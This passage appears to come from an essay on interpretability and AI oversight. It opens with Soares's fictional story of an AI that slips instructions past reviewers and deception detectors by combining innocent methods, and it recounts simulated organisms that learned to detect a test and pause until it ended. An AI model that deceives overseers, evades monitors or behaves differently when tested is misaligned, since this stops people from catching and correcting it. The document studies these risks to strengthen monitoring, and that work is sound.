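The AI found a way to get its instructions past the reviewers without having a thought that its mechanisms for detecting deception would flag. Those mechanisms had never operated on abstract networks, and making them do so might have damaged the AI's ability to play strategy games or route data. Every method the AI used was useful and innocent. If inspectors had listed all its components the day before, they would have found none for deception.

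Soares calls the story fanciful and doesn't expect a real AI to think like this. The story illustrates Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that an AI good at finding advantages in general will tend to find the advantages of deception too. Soares thinks developers could address this in two ways, by building an AI whose goals deception would not serve or by understanding its thinking well enough to notice when harmless methods begin to combine in a harmful way. The second requires much better interpretability than anyone has, so the essay is partly an argument for more of it.

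Mark Xu of ARC, who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would use an abstract network instead of a more ordinary way around the block. Soares thought this was a fair question. Xu also suggested that the story was really about an AI that fails to understand the consequences of its actions, but Soares disagreed.

One reader objected that the AI in the story wants to solve its biology problem but has no comparable desire to be honest. An AI that wanted both would use its intelligence to notice when a plan might mislead someone, and would be glad to find a clearer way to communicate. Another participant doubted that training could produce this, because punishing an AI for deceptive thoughts might leave it with little more than reflexes, which it would later treat as obstacles. The first reader saw no reason why one desire must defeat the other. An agent that tries to maximise $\log A + \log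 B$ divides its effort between $A$ and $B$ and has no reason to give up either. This shows that a stable balance is possible, but not how to train an AI to have one.

Another proposal was to check the finished plan, whatever thoughts had led to it. The developers could give the plan back to the AI and read its activations to see whether it recognises the plan as deceptive. This might work in the story, because the plan would include the schedule of small requests followed by a large one. A tool that looked for information about oversight might also find the numbers in the abstract network that represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's work. However, these checks would work only once the AI had begun to combine its methods, so they could give a warning during the event but not a year before.

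A real case supports part of Soares's argument. According to *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms in 2000 and wanted to stop them from evolving to reproduce faster. After each mutation, he measured the new organism's rate of reproduction in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it reproduced faster than its parent. Eventually the organisms evolved to recognise the test and pause their reproduction until it was over, though they had no intention of deceiving anyone. Ofria finally succeeded by watching for the particular behaviour he didn't want and shutting it down when it began.

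Unlike Soares's AI, the organisms had evolved a mechanism that paused reproduction during the test, so someone who understood their code could have found it. The case shows that misleading behaviour doesn't require an intention to mislead, but it doesn't show that such behaviour can arise without leaving anything to inspect.

### Keeping a finding up to date

If a system can change in these ways, developers have to treat an inspection result as applying only to the version and setting they inspected. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation of a model at one stage of training may not apply at another. Even when an ability stays the same, the components that produce it can change.

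A small change in a model can make an old tool unreliable. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) measured how similar a model's activations were before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. The similarity of the raw activations stayed above 0.96. But when the researchers used the same sparse autoencoder to read features from both versions, the similarity of the features fell as low as 0.557.

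A score close to 1 can hide a lot. If two activations have the same length and a similarity of 0.98, the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{2(1 - 0.98)} = 0.2$$

or a fifth of their length, which could be enough to switch many features on or off. A developer who sees different features after fine-tuning therefore can't tell immediately whether the model now works differently or the autoencoder no longer reads it properly. Testing the tool again on examples with known answers would help.

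Comparing versions of a model directly is a more focused way to look for problems, but it can also produce false alarms. The direction that represents a feature can rotate during fine-tuning, so current tools may report an old feature as new. Barez and colleagues recommend treating such reports as hypotheses and testing them, as Wang and colleagues did by steering.

Developers who compare two versions of a model only on everyday questions could miss most of the change. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to play a version of the word game Taboo. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations roughly three to five times as much on prompts about the game as on neutral ones. Developers usually know what they trained a model on and can include prompts about that subject, but side effects may appear elsewhere. *Introspecting Alignment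 Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) explores whether models can describe such side effects themselves. Such descriptions could help developers decide where to look, though a model that has become deceptive might give a false one.

A model may also retain earlier behaviour that it no longer shows. In *Representational Inertia* (2026), researchers copied activations from a model's earlier version into the fine-tuned one. The later layers processed them without difficulty and behaved like the earlier version. So if a developer has trained a fault away, much of the mechanism behind it may still work.

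Developers could decide in advance when they will stop relying on an earlier finding. Reasonable conditions would include:

- any further training, even if it is brief
- a new tool, a longer memory, or permission to learn during use
- a drop in the inspection tool's accuracy on examples with known answers
- a shift in activations on a fixed set of prompts that exceeds an agreed limit
- the appearance of an ability that the model lacked at the time of the inspection

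Some abilities appear too quickly for occasional checks. In one group of models, the mechanism for continuing a repeated sequence formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. A developer who inspected one of these models every 10 billion tokens would find the mechanism missing at the start of training and complete at the next check. To catch a dangerous ability while it forms, developers would have to check more often, at least around the point where they expect it to appear based on smaller models.

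Developers also need to test new abilities in stages. They could first give a model a new tool in a sealed environment, then let it use the tool on real tasks with a person approving each action, and extend its permissions only after inspecting it again. An AI that learns continuously has no natural break between versions, so its developers would have to pause its learning, inspect a frozen copy, and let the AI resume learning only if they were satisfied.
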